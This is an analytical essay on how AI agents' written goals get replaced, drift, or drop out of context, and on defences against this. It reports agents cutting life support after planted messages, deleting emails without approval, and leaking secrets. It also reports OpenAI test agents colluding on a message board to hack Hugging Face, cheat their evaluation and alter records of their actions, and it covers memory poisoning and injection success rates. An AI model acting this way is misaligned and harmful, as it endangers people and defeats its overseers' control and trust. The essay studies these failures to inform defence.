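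That is encouraging for written goals, since an agent can check a false belief about the world against evidence. If another station had really been running life support, its actions would have appeared in the readings. The agent could not check the rehearsal storyline this way, because a perfect rehearsal would produce the same readings as the real thing. The invoice assistant is in a similar position when a supplier reports a phone call that the assistant cannot verify.

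Agents that refused often understood where the message was heading just as well as those that complied. A GPT-6 agent that had received only the first part, which named no equipment, replied that it would not shut down life support for four living people. Refusing depended on whether the agent accepted the message as legitimate, and that depended largely on the label. Given the same text, Grok 4.7 cut life support in every episode under the trusted label and in none under the peer label.

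The stakes seem to have mattered much less. In 12 of the 23 comparisons between the lethal message and the harmless one, the agents either always complied with both or always refused both, so those comparisons can't distinguish the two messages. Agents carried out the lethal request more often than the harmless one in six of the other 11, equally often in two and less often in three. Under the trusted label, life support was off at the end of a watch in 13 of 17 GPT-5.6 episodes with the lethal message, whereas agents given the harmless request dropped the redundant reading in five of 17. This doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 values a procedure above a life, because the agent could check the claim about the procedure against its system prompt but couldn't check the claim about the rescue station, and Habdank had spent longer refining the lethal messages. Still, these episodes show no sign that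 a duty to protect people resists pressure better than a duty to take a redundant reading.

### How far to trust the lunar results

The study is a preprint by one author, and its samples are small. An agent that never fails in six episodes could still have a true failure rate as high as 39 per cent. Habdank chose his statistical tests after seeing the data, and he used an automated reviewer running on Grok 4.7 to select which episodes to discard. None of the discarded episodes were Grok 4.7's own failures. Restoring the incomplete episodes that had received an attack would add six shutdowns in total. Habdank has released the 720 episode records, so others can check them.

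The success rates are for attacks that he selected because they worked. He went through nine versions and about twenty storylines, testing mainly against Grok. He then gave each model family the storyline that had succeeded against it in early trials, so the Grok and Claude models mostly faced a different message from the GPT models. An early phase allows a fairer comparison, because Grok 4.6 and one variant of GPT-5.6 faced the same three storylines. Under the trusted label, agents of both models cut life support every time. Under the peer label, Grok 4.6 did so in 7 of 18 episodes and GPT-5.6 in 10 of 19. Under the untrusted label, Grok 4.6 did so in none of 15 and GPT-5.6 in 4 of 17. On this evidence, GPT-5.6 was at least as easy to get to start a shutdown as Grok 4.6, but less likely to persist.

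GPT-6's record has a similar weakness, because Habdank tested it with a message that had defeated GPT-5.6 rather than writing a new one for it. An attack adapted to GPT-6 might do much better, as the retrained attackers did against improved versions of KataGo.

Another difficulty is that the habitat wasn't real, and some agents knew it. Before the attack began, Grok 4.7 referred to its surroundings as a simulation in 54 of 72 episodes, while Grok 4.6 did so in 6 of 84 with the same prompt. Five of the six Grok 4.7 agents that cut life support under the trusted label had made such a remark. The message then told them that the habitat was a rehearsal, which was close to the truth. But five of the six agents under the peer label had also made the remark, and none of them cut anything, so suspicion alone doesn't explain the shutdowns. GPT-5.6 returned no record of its reasoning, so nobody can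 tell whether GPT-6 behaved better because it was better at recognising a test.

Most of the alarming numbers come from episodes with the trusted label, in which the system prompt told the agent to treat the channel as its assignment. The same prompt told it to keep the crew alive and didn't say which instruction took priority. An agent that obeyed the message made a terrible choice between conflicting instructions, but it wasn't following a stranger's text that it had reason to distrust. Habdank defends the design because a serious attacker would look for a channel that the agent trusts. For the invoice firm, this would be like a thief who has taken over the finance manager's account. A thief who knows only the assistant's public address is closer to the untrusted label, under which the attack mostly failed. Even the four successes against GPT-5.6 under that label are doubtful evidence about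 strangers, because a heading above the message generally still described it as the agent's commission.

Despite these doubts, the study shows that text alone, with no access to the sensors, tools or weights, can make some recent agents give up the purpose their prompt puts above all others, and keep to the change as evidence against it accumulates. The study provides little evidence of how often this would happen outside the simulator.

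### Drift in a trading fund

Agents can also lose their goals when nobody is trying to take them away. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had a model manage a simulated investment fund with one goal in its system prompt, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Each step represents a quarter of trading. The stocks fall into two groups, one for each goal, so the researchers could read the agent's goal from its purchases without asking it. They measured drift as

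drift = *b* − *e*

where *b* is the share of the available budget that the agent spends on stocks that suit its goal in an undisturbed run, and *e* is the same share in the test run. If an agent spends 80 per cent in the undisturbed run and 60 per cent in the test, its drift is 0.2. Drift in the agent's favour counts as zero.

In the first test, the agent traded for 30 steps while it received news and emails that favoured the other goal, such as complaints from pension trustees about poor returns. None of the messages told it to change its goal. The test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all long since superseded. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the system prompt simply stated a profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it stated an emissions goal.

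Some of this drift may be ordinary judgement. A human manager told to seek profit might well conclude, after hearing from one worried stakeholder after another, that the fund's priorities had changed. When Arike and colleagues added two sentences to tell the models that the stated goal was the only one and that they should ignore the other goal, drift fell sharply in every model. This counts in favour of written goals, because the change required no retraining.

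The second test removed the outside pressure. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit as a means to cutting emissions, then switch back once the fund reached a certain size. This comes close to testing whether an agent will keep pursuing a means as an end, as the agent in the maze with chests and keys did. All the models drifted more as the first phase grew longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs it never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

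To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues put a long stretch of meaningless text between the goal and the decision. This had little effect on most models, so distance from the prompt doesn't explain much. When they instead replaced the agent's replies and tool calls in the history with a repeated nonsense sentence, drift rose as the nonsense accumulated, which suggests that models tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their history. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

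At the end of the runs that combined the switch with outside pressure, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. GPT-4o mini usually gave one that conflicted with its prompt, having replaced its goal without reading any instruction to do so.

### Newer models and other agents' histories

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and with GPT-4o mini for comparison. Over 30 steps under pressure, only GPT-4o mini showed more than minor fluctuations. The form of drift that Arike and colleagues had found was largely gone within a year.

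Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had newer models continue from its full history. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini, which had resisted the emails perfectly, continued the drift and often made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned reliably to the goal in the system prompt. The others could also read the prompt, but they often followed the record of GPT-4o mini's bad decisions instead, even though it contained no false claim about the world and no new task.

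Another of their experiments bears on the claim that written goals are easy to change. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers edited its system prompt to call for lower emissions. Agents on the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Agents on Qwen3 and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched.

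A model's resistance to one form of redirection is a poor guide to its resistance to another. To see whether models that rank the system prompt above other text also resist drift, Menon and colleagues placed a user's message with the opposite goal straight after the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time, but the next most likely to follow it was Qwen3, which drifted in several other tests. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, although they had adopted new goals from the system prompt without trouble.

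The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned order, and they recovered from a bad history more easily than in the trading fund. Few people would want an agent to hold so firmly to that goal, and Menon and colleagues note that an agent that resists drift may also resist correction.

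### When the model's training favours the other side

In both of those settings the agent chose between goals that someone had written. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) instead tested a written rule against values the model had probably learned in training. Their agents completed 12 programming tasks in a row under a rule in the project's AGENTS.md file. In one experiment, the rule told the agent to pass on user records without anonymising them, and in some runs code comments raised concerns about privacy law. Other experiments set convenience or speed against security. Each experiment also had a reversed version, in which the rule favoured privacy or security and the comments argued against it.

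Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini tended to abandon a rule when the comments appealed to privacy or security, and rarely did so when the comments pushed the other way. GPT-5 mini almost never broke the rule on user records without the comments and almost always broke it with them. When speed conflicted with security, it obeyed the rule on the first task but broke it in every run by the ninth. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, stopped making records anonymous under pressure, although its rule required it to. The experiments covered only three models, with ten runs each on small, somewhat artificial projects, which is too little to establish precise rates, but the first two models drifted in a consistent direction.

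Comments in a program don't set a new task, and many of these made claims about law or danger, so the mechanism is closest to reinterpretation. Like drift, it builds up over time. The result also complicates the contrast between written and trained goals, because the comments worked by appealing to the agent's trained values. Someone who can write comments could invent a security problem to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions. But the same values would presumably help an agent refuse a rule that its owner should never have written.

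### Rules that disappear along the way

In a long run, part of a written goal can drop out of the model's input when the program running the agent replaces the record of its work with a summary, as Codex does. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined such summaries in a test where agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. Three rules against cheating forbade copying the original, using the internet and building on the original's code. The instruction for writing the summary asked for constraints that should persist.

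On average, the first summary had lost about one of the three rules and the tenth had lost nearly two, because each summary builds on the previous one without restoring lost rules. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. At least for the two models with the largest capacity for text, the agents' scores barely depended on how often the program summarised. The agents could reread their own files to see what they were building, but the rules were not in those files.

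Salle and colleagues do not blame the cheating on the loss of rules from summaries. The agents that cheated had begun before the first summary, and an agent in the middle of breaking a rule may have little reason to write it down. They also studied 44 real sessions between programmers and agents, which contained 269 user instructions. Summaries lost only 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what features to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

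*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports a test, with no planted text, that comes closer to showing cause and effect. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b was told to look through an inbox and suggest messages to delete, but to delete nothing until the user approved. In 100 sessions, no agent deleted anything before the program summarised its history. Afterwards, agents deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had kept the goal of tidying the inbox but left out the instruction to wait.

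An agent can become less likely to obey a prohibition as a conversation goes on, even when the prohibition remains in its input. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials on 12 models in which an agent investigated a technical fault under eight rules. Three rules told it to include something in every response, and five told it to leave something out. When the input contained many extra tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3's obedience to a ban on bullet points fell from 73 per cent at the fifth turn to 33 per cent at the sixteenth, though it still included a required reference number every time. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. All eight rules concerned the format of the responses, so it is unclear whether obedience to a ban on something dangerous would decline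 as quickly. Training may well have given a model reasons to avoid real harm that it doesn't have for avoiding bullet points.

These findings are a problem for the case for written goals, because the constraint Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose, "Do not harm humans", is a prohibition. In real sessions and in Gamage's trials, prohibitions were among the first things agents lost, while the task persisted. The invoice assistant might keep paying invoices long after it had lost the rule about approval, and its output would look normal to anyone who only checked that suppliers were paid.

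Lost text can't explain everything that goes wrong in a long run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model derailed in some runs and seldom recovered. The derailments weren't clearly related to how full the model's input was.

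Real work also lacks the clear line between right and wrong choices that lets researchers score drift in a trading fund. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that no standard criterion yet separates drift from reasonable adaptation. An agent that correctly reorders its priorities in response to new intelligence may produce the same plan as one that has misunderstood its commander.

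## Whether a redirection lasts and spreads to other agents

Nearly all the agents in those tests worked alone, and any goals they had picked up ended with the run. The exceptions were the newer models that Menon and colleagues started from GPT-4o mini's history, several of which continued its mistakes. If the invoice assistant pays one false invoice and starts the next day with no memory of it, the firm loses one payment. The firm has a bigger problem if the assistant saved a note of what it learned, or if other agents read what it wrote.

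Duration and spread also make each other worse. Suppose that planted text survives for *d* sessions, that *c* new agents read the affected agent's output in each session, and that each reader has a probability *t* of adopting the text and passing it on. Each affected agent then affects, on average, this many others:

*R* = *d* × *c* × *t*

Suppose, for illustration, that a text has five readers per session and each has a one-in-ten chance of adopting it. If the text lasts one session, *R* is 0.5, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches two on average, counting the first, before it dies out. If the text lasts four sessions, *R* is 2, and each round affects twice as many agents as the last until the readers run out or somebody stops it. A note can therefore spread further just by staying in a file longer.

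### How a stranger's text becomes the agent's own note

Planted text affects a later session only if the agent writes it to persistent memory, the program later retrieves it, and the model acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested all three steps in *Hidden in Memory*, using documents, web pages and code repositories that led an assistant to store an invented memory about its user. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their main figures. The most susceptible model stored the false memory in 99.8 per cent of cases. When a later session retrieved such a memory, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of tests. How often all three steps succeeded depended heavily on the model and on the software that manages its memories.

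A planted memory can remain inactive for a long time. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) explains that it has no effect until the user makes an ordinary request of the right kind, such as asking the agent to send an email. The program then retrieves the memory, and the agent treats it as trusted. If the invoice assistant misbehaved in June because of an email from March, the firm could search June's mail and not find the cause. Some planted memories are never retrieved, because the software may have condensed them or deleted them in favour of newer ones.

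The text also gains authority by being copied. When the assistant copies a claim from a low-ranking email into its notes, it reads that claim in the next session from its own file, perhaps right beside the firm's standing instructions. The program labels text by its current location and doesn't record its source.

Planted text need not contain an instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives an example in which a document states a false rule as though it were routine office practice, and the agent stores it as policy. Similarly, the invoice assistant might save a note of a false claim in a supplier's terms about which orders count as approved. A few weeks later, the note would look like something the firm had decided.

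### Rules planted in advance

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, studied what happens once harmful text is in the files. They built a workspace for an invented user, a software engineer, with plain-text files on the user's coding habits, finances and general preferences. They put a harmful rule into one file, then gave the agent an ordinary task to which the rule was relevant. One rule required code that exposes the user's private login key. Another required installing an outdated software package with known security holes, and another required recommending a particular credit card.

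They tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with two models each. The table gives the attack success rate over ten attempts.

| Model | Exposed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models never exposed the key, which was the most obviously malicious request. The package looked like normal setup work, and the card looked like a user's preference. GPT-5.2's zero for the package is misleading because the model accepted the rule as legitimate but didn't run the installation. Each rule was also in a different file, so the columns mix the effect of the request with the effect of its location.

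Gadgil and colleagues then ran sequences in which the agent met the same rule twice, with an unrelated task in between. Haiku exposed the key in 60 per cent of the first sessions and all of the second sessions. The first session had left the harmful code in the project, and Gadgil and colleagues think finding it there made the agent less suspicious of the rule.

In every session of these sequences, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key but left the rule in the file. When it met the credit card rule, it identified it as a probable injection, told the user which lines to look at and asked whether to delete them. The rule was still there at the end of nine sequences out of ten. The workspace's own files told agents to update them without asking, so Opus was more careful than its instructions required, as Herd's good employee would be when editing standing orders. But unless someone answers, the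 rule stays in the file for the next session, which may run on a weaker model. Gadgil and colleagues give the example of a user who switches to a cheaper model when nearing a usage limit.

Other models did edit the files. In some sequences, GPT-5.2 and Haiku deleted the card rule and wrote their own policy against pushing products. Both GPT models usually replaced the rule about the key with a security rule. However, GPT-5.2 saw nothing wrong with the package rule and made matters worse by moving it from a preferences file, which an agent reads only if it thinks the file is relevant, into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads at the start of every session. The rule therefore reached the more trusted file without an attacker having to access that file.

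These results all start from text that the researchers planted themselves. They also tried to get agents to write such rules into their own files after reading outside material, and found this difficult, though they give no rate. They were testing files that tell the agent how to behave, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues tested a store of facts about the user, which an assistant is supposed to collect. Agents may store facts more readily than orders, which could explain the 99.8 per cent in that study. If so, false notes about approvals should worry the invoice firm more than notes that openly change the assistant's job. People can also add harmful rules by hand, since many users now copy configuration files that strangers have published.

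### From one agent to the next

One agent's output is often another's input, as a message, a shared file or a piece of code. Shared memory also carries text from one agent to another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an attack called MINJA, in which someone who could only talk to an agent got false records into its memory, and those records then shaped its answers to other users. It adds that private memories limit the damage, whereas a store or summary shared by a fleet of agents can affect them all at once.

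Some planted text works like a computer worm and gets the agent that reads it to send it on, as Greshake and colleagues warned. Such a worm is a deliberate attempt to raise *t* in the formula above. But agents can also pass text on in the ordinary course of work, even when it contains no instruction to do so.

In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, Sidot (2026) built a chain of five agents that turned requests from outsiders into finished software. One agent sorted the requests, one wrote the code, one scanned it for security problems, one reviewed it, and the last approved and released it. Each ran on a different model. A single outside request asked for a usage-reporting feature that would in fact have sent the program's secrets to a stranger. In some of the 280 runs, the request also claimed that the security team had approved it. The secrets were fake and nothing left the test system.

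With the claimed approval, the scanner let about 80 per cent of the harmful code through. Without it, the scanner let through about 65 per cent, blocking 42 of 119 attempts. One reviewer mentioned in its notes that the code sent out the secret settings, but cited the prior approval and approved the change. It had seen the evidence and accepted a stranger's claim about what it meant. This resembles the invoice assistant's phone call, except that several checkers in a row accepted the claim. The scanner and the reviewer were still doing their assigned jobs, so this is a case of reinterpretation.

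The final outcome was milder. With the scanner, the chain released the harmful code in 4 of 40 runs with the claimed approval and 2 of 40 without it, too small a difference to mean much. Sidot notes that the agent that wrote the code sometimes removed the secrets itself. Without the scanner, the chain released the harmful code in 35 to 55 per cent of runs with the claimed approval. So a checker that missed most of the bad code still prevented a good deal of harm, which counts in favour of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal that a second model should grade an agent's plans.

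Sidot also told some checkers that they were the only safeguard and others that they were one of several, and this made no statistically reliable difference. Asking the scanner to explain what it had checked raised its blocking rate from 20 to 44 per cent when it was told it was the only safeguard, but the rate stayed flat otherwise.

The study covers one scenario with one set of models, some of them old. It comes from Senthex, a firewall company that recorded the runs with its own product. Sidot's conclusion that defences should track where a request came from favours the company's business. However, he published the data and the hypotheses that failed.

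### Agents that read each other's messages

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had planted any text. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents and some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal server.

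The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the research non-profit and one from Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

The timing suggests that the agents joined because of what they read. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part when one posted a working way in and another confirmed it, and participation then rose quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. The agents also got the login details and methods from the board, so most of the 700 probably could not have taken part without reading it.

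It is harder to tell whether the messages changed what the agents wanted. METR had AI analysts label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the program that would score the test, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
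| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels closely. Taken at face value, they suggest that most agents joined because they expected the attack to help them cheat on the test, and that most had wanted to cheat before they found the board. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and those agents usually found the messages while looking for a way around the test. The agents on the board were therefore not a typical sample. METR examined only agents that had used the board, so it could not compare them with agents that had equally impossible tasks but no messages to read.

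According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an agent stuck on an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet on 8 May, four days before any agent is known to have left a note for another. OpenAI had also trained the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A researcher suggested to METR that the collaboration training might explain why agents acted on requests from the board, but testing this was outside METR's remit.

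The best evidence that messages overrode an assigned goal comes from agents that gave up their own chances on the test. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their task, to get information that only the other agents could use. One agent reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it resolved to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did. Many of these agents believed that their own score was already lost, so they seemed to have little to lose.

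Agents also spread an honest mistake through the board. They had concluded from a published paper about the test that a second examiner would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had no such examiner, and METR thinks the agents could have passed with a simple cheat that they worked out within hours. But hundreds of them spent days on ways to fool the nonexistent examiner, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

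Messages occasionally dissuaded agents from acting. One agent asked the board whether it should email a real researcher to request access to data. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. A third agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, even though many agents stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

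Deleting the text did not end the behaviour. On 6 July, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the server, which erased an earlier message board, and by 8 July agents had built another. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained during the weeks when the first board existed. If that training taught them to look for such a channel, a habit that began in messages had become part of the model's weights, and deleting messages would not remove it. Neither report tests this explanation, and the later agents may have arrived at the same idea independently because they had the same problem and the same server. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

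### Who reads the record

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect people to notice a language agent's bad plans because the plans are in plain language. This works in small cases. Opus 4.7 told its user which lines of the file were suspect, and anyone who read the reviewer's note in Sidot's chain could have asked the security team whether it had approved anything.

The Hugging Face agents' written records were also fairly easy to interpret. Their messages were in clipped English that is hard to follow without context, but their reasoning was sometimes remarkably frank. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." Within weeks, METR could explain reasonably well why agents joined the attack, which nobody could do for a network that keeps no record in words.

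People didn't use that record in time. OpenAI dates the first note between agents to 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert about network activity led responders to the board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incidents still did not see the significance of the messages. An alert about unusual account activity finally exposed the agents' role on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. All of these alerts came from security tools that monitored networks and accounts, and none came from a person reading a plan.

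No agent told a human about the hacking or cheating either. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six.

The amount of text explains part of the failure. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, that is about a billion words, or more than thirty years of full-time reading for one person at 250 words a minute. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in computing credits, and had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They overlooked data and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no sign that its agents lied but couldn't rule it out.

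Monitoring a single agent for attacks on outsiders is much easier than reconstructing the work of 1,200 agents afterwards. OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe, but they weren't in use during the test, so the claim is untested.

Even someone who reads an agent's whole record has to assume that it is accurate. At least 20 per cent of the agents that METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained successful alterations. The agents wanted to fool the test's scoring program and seldom considered deceiving people. They did not try to disguise their reasoning, the most revealing part of the record. Every alteration METR found was a small and obvious trial, but METR acknowledges that a more skilful one would have been harder to find.

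## Whether the weakness can be closed while goals stay easy to correct

People understood the agents' messages only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The invoice firm would do better to prevent a stranger's email from steering its assistant, but the firm still needs to be able to steer the assistant. The finance manager may change the approval rule next month, or tell the assistant to stop halfway through a batch of payments, and the assistant should comply at once.

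Engineers mostly rely on three defences. They train the model to give some sources of text priority over others, they screen text before the model reads it, or they settle the agent's plan before it reads anything from outside.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers write training conversations in which low-ranking text, such as an email, contradicts high-ranking text, such as the firm's rule, and reward the model for following the rule. They also need examples in which the email asks for something the rule allows, because a model that ignored all its email would fail to make legitimate payments. OpenAI's gpt-oss models learned their ranking of roles through this general kind of training.

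With this defence, the firm can leave its mailbox open and give the assistant any task it likes. But the defence guarantees nothing, because the ranking is only a habit, which may differ from the one the developers intended. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, with SecAlign, a version further trained to resist prompt injection. Each model worked as an email assistant that could send messages. In some tests the user had asked only for a summary of the mail, so the assistant should have sent nothing.

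| | Llama 3.3 | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Replied to a neutral email when the user wanted only a summary | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Replied to an email that falsely claimed permission, same request | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Flagged planted commands when told to report anything suspicious | 89.8% | 54.6% |

When the user had authorised replies, both models sent them more than 97 per cent of the time. The last row covers 4,300 attacks that people wrote for a public contest. Neither model obeyed any of them, but SecAlign was much worse at reporting them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the extra training may have suppressed reactions to familiar attack patterns without teaching the model what the user had allowed.

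The false claims of permission raised each model's rate of unwanted replies by only three or four percentage points, so most of those replies came from the assistant being over-eager. The system prompt contributed by telling the assistant to act directly when action was appropriate and not to ask the user first. Both models are also well behind the current leaders. Still, the comparison shows that a model can get better at ignoring planted commands without getting better at staying within its instructions.

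### Screening the mail

The firm could instead put a classifier between the mailbox and the assistant. This smaller model scores each message on how much it looks like an attack, and ordinary software holds back any message that scores above a threshold. An attacker then has to get past both models.

The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose the firm receives 10,000 emails a month, ten of which contain planted text, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of attacks but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of genuine emails. It stops nine attacks and about 100 genuine emails. If the firm raises the threshold to block fewer genuine emails, more attacks get through. Developers face the same trade-off with the classifiers they use against misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the company's classifiers for cyber-security requests will continue to block some harmless uses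 out of caution.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether classifiers can detect a lie about permission. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails, identical except for one clause. In one email the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, while in the other it said only something neutral, such as that an automated reply would be fine. They ran two of Meta's classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails.

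Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless message, so a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

The classifiers' poor scores are unsurprising. Both look for the typical features of planted commands, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian kept those features out of the emails. The classifiers also saw only the email, while the truth of the claim depended on what the user had said, so even a careful human reading the email alone couldn't have judged it. A classifier that also read the user's request might do better, but the two researchers didn't test one. Screening can't be expected to catch reinterpretation, in which a false statement looks exactly like a true one, but the scores don't mean that screening is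 useless.

### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

The third defence doesn't depend on the model recognising anything. In the invoice case, it would work roughly as follows.

1. A model that sees only the firm's own request writes a plan as a short program: fetch the new invoices, look up each one in the approvals record, and pay those that appear there.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the emails.
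3. A second model, which has no tools, reads each email and fills in blanks such as the invoice number and the amount.
4. The software keeps track of which values came from outside and checks them against the firm's policies before it makes a payment.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, is the best-known design of this kind. It gives a much stronger guarantee than training can. An email can supply a wrong number, but it can't add a step to the plan, such as forwarding the mailbox, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email and the model that reads the email can't act. This prevents replacement almost completely, as long as the software has no flaws.

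Reinterpretation can still succeed. If the plan takes the bank account number from the email, a thief can supply his own. To prevent this, the firm has to think in advance to write a policy that payments go only to accounts already on file. If the plan accepts an emailed statement of approval in place of a record, the assistant will accept a false statement.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolating an agent from outside content goes too far. They imagine an email in which someone asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If that is true, an agent cut off from all outside content would ignore a legitimate approval. This is a fair criticism of total isolation, but an agent with a fixed plan doesn't have to be completely cut off. Its plan can include a step that looks up approvals wherever the firm records them.

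Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's wider point is harder to answer, because some jobs consist of finding out from the mail what needs doing. A supplier might write that invoice 12 replaces invoice 9 and ask the firm to hold the older one. A sensible assistant would change its plan, but an assistant with a fixed plan would pay both invoices unless its designer had foreseen the case. Fixing the plan loses little for routine payments. But an agent meant to work for weeks on an open-ended task is valuable mostly because it can revise its plan in response to what it reads, and their argument is about agents of that kind.

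### What current models withstand

Developers now often include results for planted-text attacks in system cards, the safety reports they publish with their models. These results are hard to interpret because they depend on how many times the attacker may try and whether the attacker adjusts after a failure.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 from the June 2026 system card and described the attacks as adaptive.

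| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | up to 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with Anthropic's extra safeguards | up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5, coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

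In the rows for the graphical interface, the attacker's success rate rises from 17.8 per cent for one attempt to 78.6 per cent within 200. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would be practically certain to succeed within 200, so some of the attacks must have kept failing however often the attacker tried them. A firm whose set-up belongs to the resistant group is fairly safe, but it has no easy way of knowing that.

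How robust Fable 5 is depends on what the 0.41 per cent counts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very robust at coding. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 scored zero in a coding test and its successor, Opus 4.8, scored about 2 per cent, but this more likely reflects a harder test than a weaker model.

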